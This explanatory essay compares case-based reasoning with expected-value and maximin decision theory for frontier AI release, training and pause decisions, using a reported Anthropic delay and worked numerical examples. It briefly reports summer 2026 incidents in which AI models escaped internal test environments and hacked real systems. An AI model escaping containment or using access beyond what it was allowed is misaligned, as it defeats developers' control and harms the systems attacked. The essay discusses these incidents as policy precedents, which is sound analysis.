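# Case-based reasoning and explicit decision theory in frontier AI risk decisions

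## What are the two ways of deciding, and where do they meet in frontier AI?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The companies that build such models, and the governments that oversee them, must repeatedly decide whether the next one may go ahead, usually without knowing how much harm it could do. One way to decide is case-based reasoning, in which people settle a new case by comparing it with cases already decided. Common-law judges and many clinical ethicists work this way. The other way, explicit decision theory, starts from a general rule for choosing under uncertainty. The best-known rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A more cautious rule, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

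*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws a similar contrast, but between two designs for AI systems that make decisions themselves. One system is given written values, such as justice and fairness, and applies its interpretation of them. The other is given a set of decided cases, looks for the pattern of justice and fairness in them, and applies that pattern to the new problem. Decision theory resembles the first design, except that its rules are exact enough to calculate with.

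### One decision, argued twice

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it was delaying its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January so that it had time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). The article adds that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

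Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful use, improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on another hold, on the full internal use of a frontier model while testing continued. These were separate measures, and the six weeks apply to a model that does not exist yet, but Johnson presents them all as a single six-week delay of a release.

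A case-based reasoner would probably begin with the summer of 2026, when, as Johnson recounts, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. The next model will presumably be more capable, and if its safeguards are much the same, the earlier cases count in favour of waiting. Somebody who wanted to start in November would try to distinguish those cases by pointing out that the models that broke out were finished and had a task to carry out, whereas pretraining yields a model that nobody has yet connected to anything. The reply might be that thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist, and the discussion would then turn to past thefts of valuable secrets.

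An expected-value reasoner would compare starting in November with starting in January. Delaying is better if the expected harm it prevents (the reduction in the probability of theft times the damage a theft would do, plus the same calculation for misalignment) exceeds the expected loss from arriving six weeks later. As for that loss, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he puts the usual gap between the leading US developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than a year.

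Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the benefit with a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure measures only postponement, but Anthropic's stated reasons were security and alignment. A full calculation would also need an estimate of how much six weeks of security and alignment work lowers the chance of disaster, which is much harder to produce.

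Amodei argues that developers' choices change the odds of catastrophe, so AI development is not a roll of the dice with a fixed risk. An expected-value reasoner can accept this and assign different probabilities to each option. The decision in this case depends on how much those probabilities differ.

### The decisions at stake

The same arguments would run differently if Anthropic were deciding whether to release a finished model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, trace much of the risk from frontier AI to a small number of high-stakes choices by companies. The main ones are these:

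| Decision | What follows if the company goes ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Train further | A more capable model comes into existence, with weights worth stealing |
| Use internally | Staff can put the model to work, including on research into its successor |
| Give limited access | Chosen testers or customers can use it, and the company can cut them off |
| Release publicly | Anyone can use it through the company's service, where the company can still filter or withdraw it |
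| Publish the weights | Anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can call the copies back |
| Pause | Some or all work on more capable models stops for a time |

Internal use probably deserves more outside attention than it gets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public releases. A company can also allow some internal uses while delaying others. For example, Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

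"Pause" also covers several decisions. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops only its frontier training runs, or those and its small-scale capability research, on terms it sets itself. Its staff move to alignment and product work, and it may resume training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Irving warns that a conditional pause isn't simply easier to ask of a company than an unconditional one, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

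A government can approve a model, audit it or its developer, or block it. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial release, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a well-defined process to guard against arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but still expects contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment science.

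### Frameworks and thresholds

Companies set out how they intend to handle such decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most common tool in these frameworks is the capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a review. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. An if-then commitment is a company's promise to apply a particular safeguard or pause if a model reaches the threshold.

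A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to do X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set specific numbers. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

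The two kinds of threshold can come apart. A model's abilities stay the same whether ten people or ten million can use it, but the risk does not, and the risk also depends on how many of those people mean harm and how well society has prepared. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mostly register that a harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it more or less likely. Koessler and colleagues grant the point and still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because evaluators can test what a model can do much more reliably than anyone can estimate its contribution to a catastrophe. They would have companies define risk thresholds first and use them to help set the capability ones. (The EU's AI Act contains a cruder proxy, a compute threshold: it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took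 more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter.)

### Method, advance rule and justification

Arguments about how AI companies decide often run together a method, a rule fixed in advance and a justification.

A method is a way of reasoning from the facts to a choice, such as case-based reasoning or expected-value maximisation. An advance rule is a commitment made before the facts are known, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. It removes most of the reasoning at the time of the decision, but rarely all of it. Somebody at Anthropic still has to judge whether a given model "advances the frontier". A justification is how a company explains its decision to its board, a regulator or the public.

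Conventional risk management puts these at different stages. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, later compares its findings with those criteria, and then documents its reasons for going ahead. Amodei's essay belongs to the last stage, so readers cannot infer from it how Anthropic made its decision. The company's leaders might have calculated the risks first and then written about standards, or they might equally have been alarmed by the summer's incidents and found the arguments afterwards.

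The term "safety case" can also cause confusion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has no special connection with cases in the judge's sense. The argument might rest on a calculation that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit, or on a comparison with an earlier model that did no harm. A safety case is a form of justification, but having to write one before release may well change a company's decision.

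### Where a fixed trigger comes from

People can arrive at the same capability threshold through case-based reasoning or explicit decision theory, though a threshold can look like the product of decision theory because it is precise and leaves little to discretion.

Koessler and colleagues describe the calculating route. The company sets a risk threshold, then builds a risk model that maps the pathways from an AI model's abilities to harm. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the threshold unless safeguards were added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will tolerate at most one extra successful biological attack per thousand years. Its risk model assumes that two groups a year attempt one, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. AI help that raised that chance to 6 in 10,000 would use up the allowance, since two attempts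 times an extra 5 in 10,000 is 1 in 1,000 a year. The company then looks for the test results that correspond to that much help and sets them as its capability threshold.

A committee could write a trigger without any of this arithmetic, and the wording might be identical. It could study the models that escaped their test environments in 2026, work out what they could do that earlier models could not, and require stronger containment for any model with that ability.

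In practice the two routes mix. Koessler and colleagues suggest using near misses and small-scale harms to work out which abilities would breach the risk limit, which brings past cases into the calculation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as tools for making policy. It draws on the history of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data, but explicitly cautions that AI companies' motives may differ from theirs, much as a judge distinguishes a precedent from the case at hand.

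How a trigger was set starts to matter when a new AI model doesn't fit it. People who calculated the trigger can change an input in their risk model, while people who based it on past incidents have to ask whether the new AI model is enough like the old ones. Either method can go wrong, and it isn't obvious in advance which goes wrong more often.

### What would count as evidence

One question is which method carries over better to capabilities that nobody has seen before. Good evidence would come from instances where someone recorded a judgement beforehand, the capability was new at the time, and the outcome later became known. Researchers can then score probabilities by checking whether events that forecasters put at 10% happen about one time in ten. They can check precedents by whether they resembled the new case in the respect that turned out to matter. Some of the risk-management standards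 that Ziosi and colleagues review already call for comparing predicted with actual outcomes.

A year without a catastrophe after a release is weak evidence about its risk, because such a year is likely whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Claims in hindsight that some method would have caught a problem are weaker still. Frontier AI has produced few suitable records, so some of the evidence has to come from courts, hospitals, forecasting tournaments and biosafety committees, and it is uncertain how well that evidence transfers.

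How well each method resists motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward the conclusion they want, often without realizing it, is also an open question. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting a limit in advance removes the opportunity to do so. They add that the limit gives companies more reason to produce low risk estimates, so the pressure may just move to the estimates. In case-based reasoning, it could move to the choice of precedents or to what counts as a relevant difference.

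Experiments could measure this directly by giving the same file to people with different stakes in the decision and comparing how far their answers diverge under each method. Company records could also help if they show that a threshold, an estimate or a favoured comparison changed shortly before a model would have failed under the old one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* contains the related standard that a risk threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Such agreement is useful, but evaluators might also agree because they all want the model released.

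A rule based on an exact number can also be gamed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and not cross them until they can monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit could be gamed, but that its concrete metric makes it less gameable than a requirement to write a viable safety case.

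Any test of this kind also depends on knowing which answer the reasoner wants, which is less obvious than it sounds. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% up on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have liked the caution, but they may also have heard rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company. Those rumours had spread through the industry that weekend, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

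## How does reasoning from cases work?

Theologians and common-law judges left the fullest records of how to reason from cases, and since the 1990s philosophers and economists have tried to state the method precisely. All of them run into the problem of deciding which similarities and differences between a past case and a new one matter, which also came up in the argument over Anthropic's delayed model.

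### Casuistry

Casuistry is the tradition of case-based moral reasoning that moves from clear paradigm cases to doubtful ones. Catholic theologians, many of them Jesuits, brought it to its height between about 1550 and 1650, largely to help priests hear confessions. According to Luna's *Reflexiones sobre los casos y la casuística en bioética*, it was forgotten after Blaise Pascal criticised it in the seventeenth century, until the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived it.

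In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin say that moral understanding is mainly the ability to recognise paradigms, such as typical cases of cruelty or kindness, which even a small child "knows at a glance". A paradigm needs no theory to support it. People who couldn't define cruelty are still sure that torturing a cat for fun is cruel.

The classical casuists began their treatment of killing with a paradigm of wrongful killing, an unprovoked attack on an innocent person. Killing an attacker to save one's own life clearly differed from this, and most casuists allowed it. They then moved by small steps to killing in defence of a neighbour, killing a thief who was making off with one's goods, and killing a man who had merely delivered an insult, each less like plain self-defence than the last.

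The casuists justified a step by citing maxims, which were short working rules such as "one may repel force with force" or "a defence should be no more violent than the threat requires". A maxim was narrower than a principle such as "respect life", and people learned it along with the kind of case it belonged to. Since maxims could conflict, the casuists also considered the circumstances: who acted, what they did, when, where, why, how and with what means. For example, a householder may use more force against a burglar at midnight than at noon, because at midnight he cannot tell whether the burglar has come to steal or to kill.

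A casuist gave the verdict a grade of confidence, such as certain, more probable or barely probable. "Probable" meant that good arguments or respected authorities supported the opinion, and did not refer to how often something happens. The verdict was also provisional, because one more circumstance could change it.

In an invented example, reviewers at an AI company use the same procedure to decide whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at designing proteins. They all agree that nobody should publish the weights of a model that can walk a novice through making a pandemic virus, so they start from that case. A model that can help only trained virologists make such a virus is one step from that case, and their own model, which mostly speeds up vaccine work, is perhaps two. One maxim is that you shouldn't hand out what you can't take back. Another is that there is little point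 in withholding a tool when equally dangerous ones are freely available. They then ask who would download the weights, whether similar weights are already public, and how carefully DNA suppliers screen their orders. They conclude, without great confidence, that accredited laboratories may have the model but the public may not, and they would reopen the question if the suppliers stopped screening.

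### Agreeing on the case but not on the reason

Jonsen and Toulmin's confidence in this method owed a lot to their experience on a committee. In 1974 the US Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, largely in response to well-publicised abuses of people in research, according to an account from the National Academies. Jonsen was one of its eleven members and Toulmin worked on its staff. They report that the members, who came from different professions and faiths, usually agreed on what researchers might do with particular groups of people, such as children or prisoners. But when the members explained their judgments in terms of principles, they could not agree on "why they agreed".

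This account comes from two insiders with a thesis to defend. The National Academies account instead describes the Commission's recommendations as based on general moral principles that it developed in its Belmont Report. The dates somewhat support Jonsen and Toulmin, because the Commission issued its recommendations on fetuses, prisoners and children before it finished the Belmont Report. But Beauchamp, a philosopher who worked on that report, writes that the Commission struggled with principles from 1974 onwards, so the members may have relied on principles they hadn't yet put into words. Even if they did reason from cases, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since eleven Americans appointed in the same year could easily share a mistake.

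The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks courts work in much the same way. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls the result an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on an outcome and a narrow reason for it, but not on a general theory to explain it. For example, people can all vote for a law protecting endangered species even if some think humans have duties to nature, others want to keep ecosystems stable, and others think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. When judges disagree about an abstraction, Sunstein (1995) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, they move to something more particular and offer no broader explanation than the case requires.

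Sunstein means this mostly as a description, but he also thinks it suits judges. They sit in groups, have many cases and little time, and must keep working together, so it helps if they can decide a case without attacking a colleague's deepest convictions. He accepts that courts sometimes need high-level theory. He also describes the opposite kind of incomplete agreement, in which people agree on an abstraction and leave the cases open. For instance, legislators may tell an agency to ensure "a margin of safety", and someone else must then decide how wide it should be.

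Incompletely theorised agreements look useful for AI companies and regulators, whose members often disagree about the main danger. A director who fears foreign spies and a director who fears that the model will escape can both vote to lock down its weights. Their agreement lasts until a case raises one concern but not the other. If staff later want to let the model work unsupervised inside a very secure building, the director who fears spies may be satisfied, but the other won't be, and their earlier vote doesn't settle the disagreement.

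### What a past decision binds

A precedent is a past decision that people treat as a reason, sometimes a binding one, for deciding similar cases the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if there are good grounds to believe it was correct, perhaps because able judges heard full argument. It has practical authority if later judges must follow it even when they think it was mistaken. Common-law courts give past decisions practical authority, but individuals seldom give it to their own past choices and simply change their minds. An AI company can likewise depart from its earlier release decisions, unless it undertakes to treat them as binding.

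Most court cases create no precedent, because the parties only disagree about what happened. When they disagree about the law, the judgment sets out the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, a ruling on the question, and who won. Only the ruling on that question binds later courts. Lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, and call the judge's other remarks *obiter dicta*.

Judges rarely state the ratio in a single sentence, so later courts have to extract it, and they can do this at different levels of generality. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that had a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling might apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Anyone who wants to use the AI incidents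 of summer 2026 as precedents also has to choose a level of generality. The incidents can be described narrowly, as models hacking companies during cybersecurity tests, or much more broadly, as models getting past limits their developers believed were in place.

A court can avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a trustee, who looks after property for somebody else, wrongly gives it away. The court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return the property, even though she acted in good faith. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The earlier ratio covers her, but the court may still let her keep the property by ruling that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her own disadvantage need not return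 it.

This move has two formal limits. The new ruling must keep the conditions in the old ratio and add to them, and it must be compatible with the result of the old case. So the court couldn't excuse the second recipient just because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient also acted in good faith and still lost.

Overruling is more drastic, because the court declares the earlier decision wrong and ends its binding force. Legal systems restrict this power. England's Court of Appeal cannot overrule decisions of the country's highest court, though it can distinguish them. Courts that can overrule their own decisions usually require more than an ordinary error, such as a decision that was plainly wrong.

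A precedent is hardest to avoid following when the new case is even stronger than the old one for the side that won. Lawyers call an argument from such a precedent *a fortiori*. If a committee held back a model because it could break into company networks, it has even more reason to hold back a model that does so more reliably and has weaker safeguards. The argument works however the ratio is worded, but only if the new case is at least as strong in every relevant respect. Successive AI models often don't meet this condition, because a company tends to improve its safeguards along with its models' abilities.

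When no ratio covers the new facts, judges can still argue by analogy. An analogy doesn't bind them, and it can be close or remote. Whether two things are analogous also depends on the question. Knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

### The reason model

If later courts can keep adding exceptions to a rule, it is hard to see how the rule constrains them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Grant Lamond answers that a precedent is a decision about which reasons were weightier in a particular case, rather than a rule, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. John Horty, a philosopher and logician, turned this idea into a formal theory called the reason model.

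In the model, a case consists of the reasons on each side, the outcome, and the reason the court cited for it. The cited reason outranks every reason, or combination of reasons, that the losing side had in that case. A later decision is permissible if the ranking it would create is consistent with the rankings from earlier decisions. Rankings are inconsistent if they require one reason both to outrank another and to be outranked by it.

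Suppose a review committee has decided one case about an AI model. A reason to restrict the model (r1) was that it could break into computer networks without human help. A reason to keep it open (o1) was that small firms would use it to find flaws in their own systems. The committee restricted the model and cited r1, so r1 now outranks o1.

The committee then considers a second model. In one version, r1 and o1 are again the only reasons. In another, the committee has an additional reason for openness, o2, which is that only vetted customers would have access and the company could cut any of them off. The committee's options are as follows.

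| Reasons present | Possible decision | Ranking it would create | Permissible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r1, o1 | Restrict, citing r1 | r1 above o1 | Yes |
| r1, o1 | Keep open, citing o1 | o1 above r1 | No |
| r1, o1, o2 | Keep open, citing o1 alone | o1 above r1 | No |
| r1, o1, o2 | Keep open, citing o1 and o2 together | o1 with o2 above r1 | Yes |
| r1, o1, o2 | Restrict, citing r1 | r1 above o1 with o2 | Yes |

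When only r1 and o1 are present, the committee has to follow its precedent. When o2 is also present, the committee may distinguish the precedent but doesn't have to. It cannot distinguish the precedent based on o1 alone, because o1 was present in the earlier case and r1 outweighed it.

The committee's decision on o2 also becomes a precedent. If it keeps the second model open, it must also keep open a third model to which exactly the same three reasons apply. If there is a new reason to restrict the third model, such as its ability to copy itself to other computers, the committee is again free to decide either way. The ranking therefore grows case by case and covers only combinations of reasons that the committee has faced or that follow from those it has faced.

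The cited reason matters as well as the outcome. Suppose the first model's safeguards were also easy to remove, which gave the committee a second reason to restrict it, r2, but the committee still cited only r1. A later model with r1 and o1 but sturdy safeguards is a weaker candidate for restriction, so the *a fortiori* argument doesn't apply to it. Under the reason model, the committee must still restrict the later model, because the committee has held that r1 is enough to defeat o1. The committee might try to avoid this by reinterpreting its first decision as resting on r1 and r2 together, but that arguably overrules part of the decision.

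*A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (Prakken, 2021) identifies simple criteria for checking whether a precedent forces a decision in a new case, based on the relevant differences between the two. It also examines versions in which features come in degrees. Frontier AI would probably need such a version, since a model that breaks into 5% of test networks and one that breaks into 90% both have r1 in the example above.

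The model takes the list of reasons as given, which makes the constraint rather weak. If o2 were "the launch event is already booked", and the committee accepted it as a reason for openness, the formal test would allow the committee to distinguish the precedent just as easily. Under Lamond's account, the committee would also have to judge honestly whether the new fact makes the case for openness stronger than it was the first time, and a booked launch event hardly does. The committee can't derive that judgement from the formal ranking, because it depends on the merits.

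### A formula for remembered results

Courts record what earlier courts decided. A company usually also knows how its earlier decisions turned out. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), built a theory on this second kind of memory, in which people rate an option by how well it worked in similar situations. The value of an act *a* is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

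Here p is the problem at hand, q is a remembered problem, and r is the result that followed (r no longer stands for a reason). The function u measures how desirable the result is, and s measures how similar the two problems are, from 0 to 1. The sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone chose *a*.

Suppose a company is choosing between a public and a limited release, and remembers three cases. The numbers are invented.

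| Option | Past result, u(r) | Similarity, s(p, q) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | +10 | 0.8 | +8 |
| Public release | −40 | 0.3 | −12 |
| Limited release | +4 | 0.6 | +2.4 |

Public release scores −4 in total and limited release scores 2.4, so the company chooses limited release. Suppose somebody then persuades colleagues that the harmful release involved a very different kind of model, and they lower its similarity from 0.3 to 0.1. That case now contributes −4 to the total for public release, which rises to 4. The company therefore chooses public release, as it would at any similarity below 0.14, even though nobody has learned anything new about how bad the harm was. Lowering the similarity score is like distinguishing a precedent, except that the score can fall by degrees.

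An option that nobody has tried has no cases to sum over, so its value is zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret zero as the decision-maker's aspiration level, the result that would just satisfy them. A decision-maker who is satisfied with a familiar option sticks to it and doesn't look for the best one. If every familiar option scores below zero, the decision-maker tries something new.

This can have odd consequences. Suppose the company becomes more ambitious and counts only results above +5 as satisfactory. It now subtracts 5 from each past result before multiplying. With the original similarities, public release scores −9.5 and limited release scores −0.6, so any untried option wins with a score of zero. If the company has never paused its research or published a model's weights, those two options tie, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

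In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), who invented the theory, call the value of zero it gives untried acts "not very plausible". They instead evaluate an act partly by the results of similar acts. Someone buying a house in a neighbourhood where she has lived before, for example, draws on her experience of the old house. Similarly, the bad results of public release would count partly against publishing the weights.

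The basic formula adds up the cases, so it also rewards an option for having a long record. Ten more harmless public releases, each worth +10 at a similarity of 0.8, would add 80 points, far outweighing the −12 from the harmful case. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) describes a variant that divides by the total similarity to give an average. With the three original cases, public release averages about −3.6 and limited release 4. Lowering the similarity of the harmful case to 0.1 still reverses the choice, but only just, because the break-even point is now about 0.11.

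Expected-value reasoning needs a list of possible states of the world and a probability for each, and it evaluates every option against the same list. Case-based decision theory instead evaluates each act against its own set of past cases, and it doesn't require probabilities. According to the publisher's description of Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, the theory is suited to problems in which states and probabilities are neither given nor easy to construct. Many decisions about frontier AI fit that description.

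The main drawback of case-based reasoning for frontier AI risk decisions is that it gives no weight to a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody remembers one. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow a memory to include other people's experiences and hypothetical cases, so the company could add an imagined disaster worth −1,000 at a similarity of 0.02. This would lower the score for public release by 20 points. But choosing 0.02 for an event that has never occurred is very much like choosing a probability.

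*Case-Based Optimization* also has a more encouraging result. Suppose someone faces the same choice repeatedly, keeps adjusting their aspirations towards the best average result so far, and occasionally raises them above it. In the long run, they will almost always choose the option with the highest expected utility (the average desirability of its results, weighted by probability). But they have to try every option many times to get there, which is a poor approach if an option could do irreversible harm.

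The similarity numbers come from the decision-maker. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) proved that if the choices a person would make given various possible histories are consistent in certain ways, an observer can use those choices to work out how similar the person considers the cases and how much they value the results. This does not establish whether the person's similarity judgments are right.

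### Which likenesses matter?

The best-known philosophical objection to casuistry is that cases don't show which of their features matter. The bioethicist John Arras, a sympathetic critic who discusses casuistry in *Methods in Bioethics* (2017), doubted that people could compare cases without some theory to pick out the relevant features. Beauchamp and his co-author James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is the standard statement of the rival approach, similarly argue that a person needs some general norm to connect one case to the next. Publishing a model's weights, for instance, is like publishing a book because anyone can copy both, but it is also like giving away a machine because the weights do work for whoever runs them. You can't learn which comparison should guide the decision just by studying books and machines.

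Lawyers have had the same argument. In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), Sunstein breaks legal analogy into five steps: an old case has certain features; a new case shares some of them; the law treated the old case in a certain way; some principle explains why; and because that principle also covers the new case, the law should treat it the same way. He thinks finding the principle is the crucial and most difficult step, and that incompletely theorised agreements make it manageable. The law review article *Bad Beginnings* calls his account of how people find the principle "quite spare and conclusory", because in it lawyers apparently just grasp the rationale.

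One reply is that experts more or less just see which similarities matter, and are entitled to rely on that. According to *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, analogical reasoning begins with perceiving a similarity, which depends on the reasoner's knowledge, training and experience. Experienced lawyers see that two contracts are alike in the way that matters before they can explain why. This reply is probably stronger for lawyers and doctors, who have seen thousands of cases, than for people who assess frontier models, who have seen a few dozen at most and don't yet know how some of them will turn out.

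Casuists also say they start with more than bare facts, because a paradigm comes with maxims. Someone who understands why it is wrong to kill an innocent person already has some idea of why self-defence is different. Jonsen gave clinicians a fixed list of topics to go through in every case: the medical situation, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and outside factors such as family and cost. Other casuists recommend comparing each new case with at least two paradigms that support opposite conclusions, which makes it harder to rely on one convenient similarity.

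Beauchamp and Childress can answer that maxims and lists of topics are themselves general norms. This seems right, but it is a weaker objection to casuistry than it might appear, because their own principles can't decide cases unaided either. Beauchamp describes principles as relatively general norms and concedes that the approach has limits. Someone still has to work out what "do no harm" requires for a particular patient, often by thinking about other patients. The two camps have moved closer together over the years, and they now disagree mostly about whether people should revise the principle or their judgment about the case when the two conflict.

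In a related proposal, *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest guiding AI systems' own answers with a store of cases that experts and members of the public have judged. They began with 33 legal questions and workshops in which 20 legal experts named the features that mattered. They intend such repositories to complement the written principles, or "constitutions", that some developers use.

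### When the settled cases are wrong

The other main objection is that the paradigms themselves may be mistaken. Arras worried that a method starting from what a society is already sure of has little power to criticise that society. For example, in the decades before the National Commission, doctors treated as ordinary research some studies that later caused outrage, and a casuist in the 1940s might well have counted them among the settled cases.

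Casuists reply that their tradition did revise its paradigms. Medieval theologians condemned all charging of interest as usury, and their paradigm was a loan to a desperate neighbour. As trade grew, casuists distinguished other cases from this one, such as a share in a risky voyage or a loan of money that the lender could have invested profitably, until the prohibition covered only a small part of lending. Critics will point out that merchants were pressing for this result. The example shows that casuists can change their conclusions, but not that the changes are improvements.

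Common-law courts make a bolder claim, that it can be right to follow a wrong decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects some of the usual arguments for this. Consistency is not a good enough reason, because treating one person unjustly is no reason to do the same to the next. Appealing to people's expectations is circular, since people are entitled to expect courts to follow precedent only if courts have a practice of doing so, and that practice needs its own justification. The remaining argument is that precedent makes decisions predictable. Judges make mistakes and disagree about the merits, and people can plan their lives better if they know how a court is likely to rule. That benefit has to outweigh the harm done by the mistaken rule, so the argument gets weaker as mistakes become more harmful. It might justify a regulator in keeping a slightly wrong rule about paperwork,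 but it would be a bad reason to release a dangerous model because an earlier one had been released.

Courts can also limit a bad precedent by declining to extend it. For centuries the common law held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. By the twentieth century many people recognised the rule as archaic and objectionable, and nobody proposed extending it by analogy to unmarried couples who lived together. But the rule still left wives unprotected, and England's highest court did not abolish it until 1991.

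## How do expected value, maximin and precautionary rules work?

Decision theorists can give weight to a catastrophe that has never happened, because they start from what might happen. They make a table of the value of each option in each possible state of the world, then apply a rule to the whole table.

Suppose a company has finished training a model. It can release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or withhold it. The safeguards may hold, they may fail in a small way that lets some users do limited harm, or they may fail catastrophically. With invented values, where higher is better, the decision looks like this:

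| Option | Safeguards hold | Limited misuse | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 100 | −50 | −10,000 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To calculate expected values, the company also needs probabilities. Say it puts limited misuse at 5% and catastrophe at p, which leaves 95% − p for the safeguards holding. The expected value of full release is then

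100 × (0.95 − p) − 50 × 0.05 − 10,000 × p = 92.5 − 10,100p

The same sum gives 58 − 1,060p for restricted release and 0 for withholding. Full release is best if p is below about 0.38%, restricted release is best between there and about 5.5%, and withholding is best above that. At a p of 1%, full release scores −8.5 and restricted release scores 47.4.

The cut-offs make it easier to see which disagreements about p affect the vote. Two directors who put p at 0.5% and 5% differ tenfold but would both vote for restricted release, while two who put it at 0.3% and 0.5% would vote differently despite nearly agreeing on p.

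### What the axioms buy

It isn't obvious why a company should care about the average result of a decision it makes only once. A traditional answer is that people who maximise expected value do better in the long run, but a catastrophe might end the run. Decision theorists now more often argue from axioms about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a version with four axioms:

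- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery that offers A is at least as good as an otherwise identical lottery that offers B.

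Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

If the values in the release table are utilities, they commit the company to accepting certain gambles. With catastrophe at −10,000, success at 100 and doing nothing at 0, the company would prefer a gamble between catastrophe and success to doing nothing whenever the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 101. Many people who would assign −10,000 to a catastrophe would refuse those odds, and they should assign it a more negative value.

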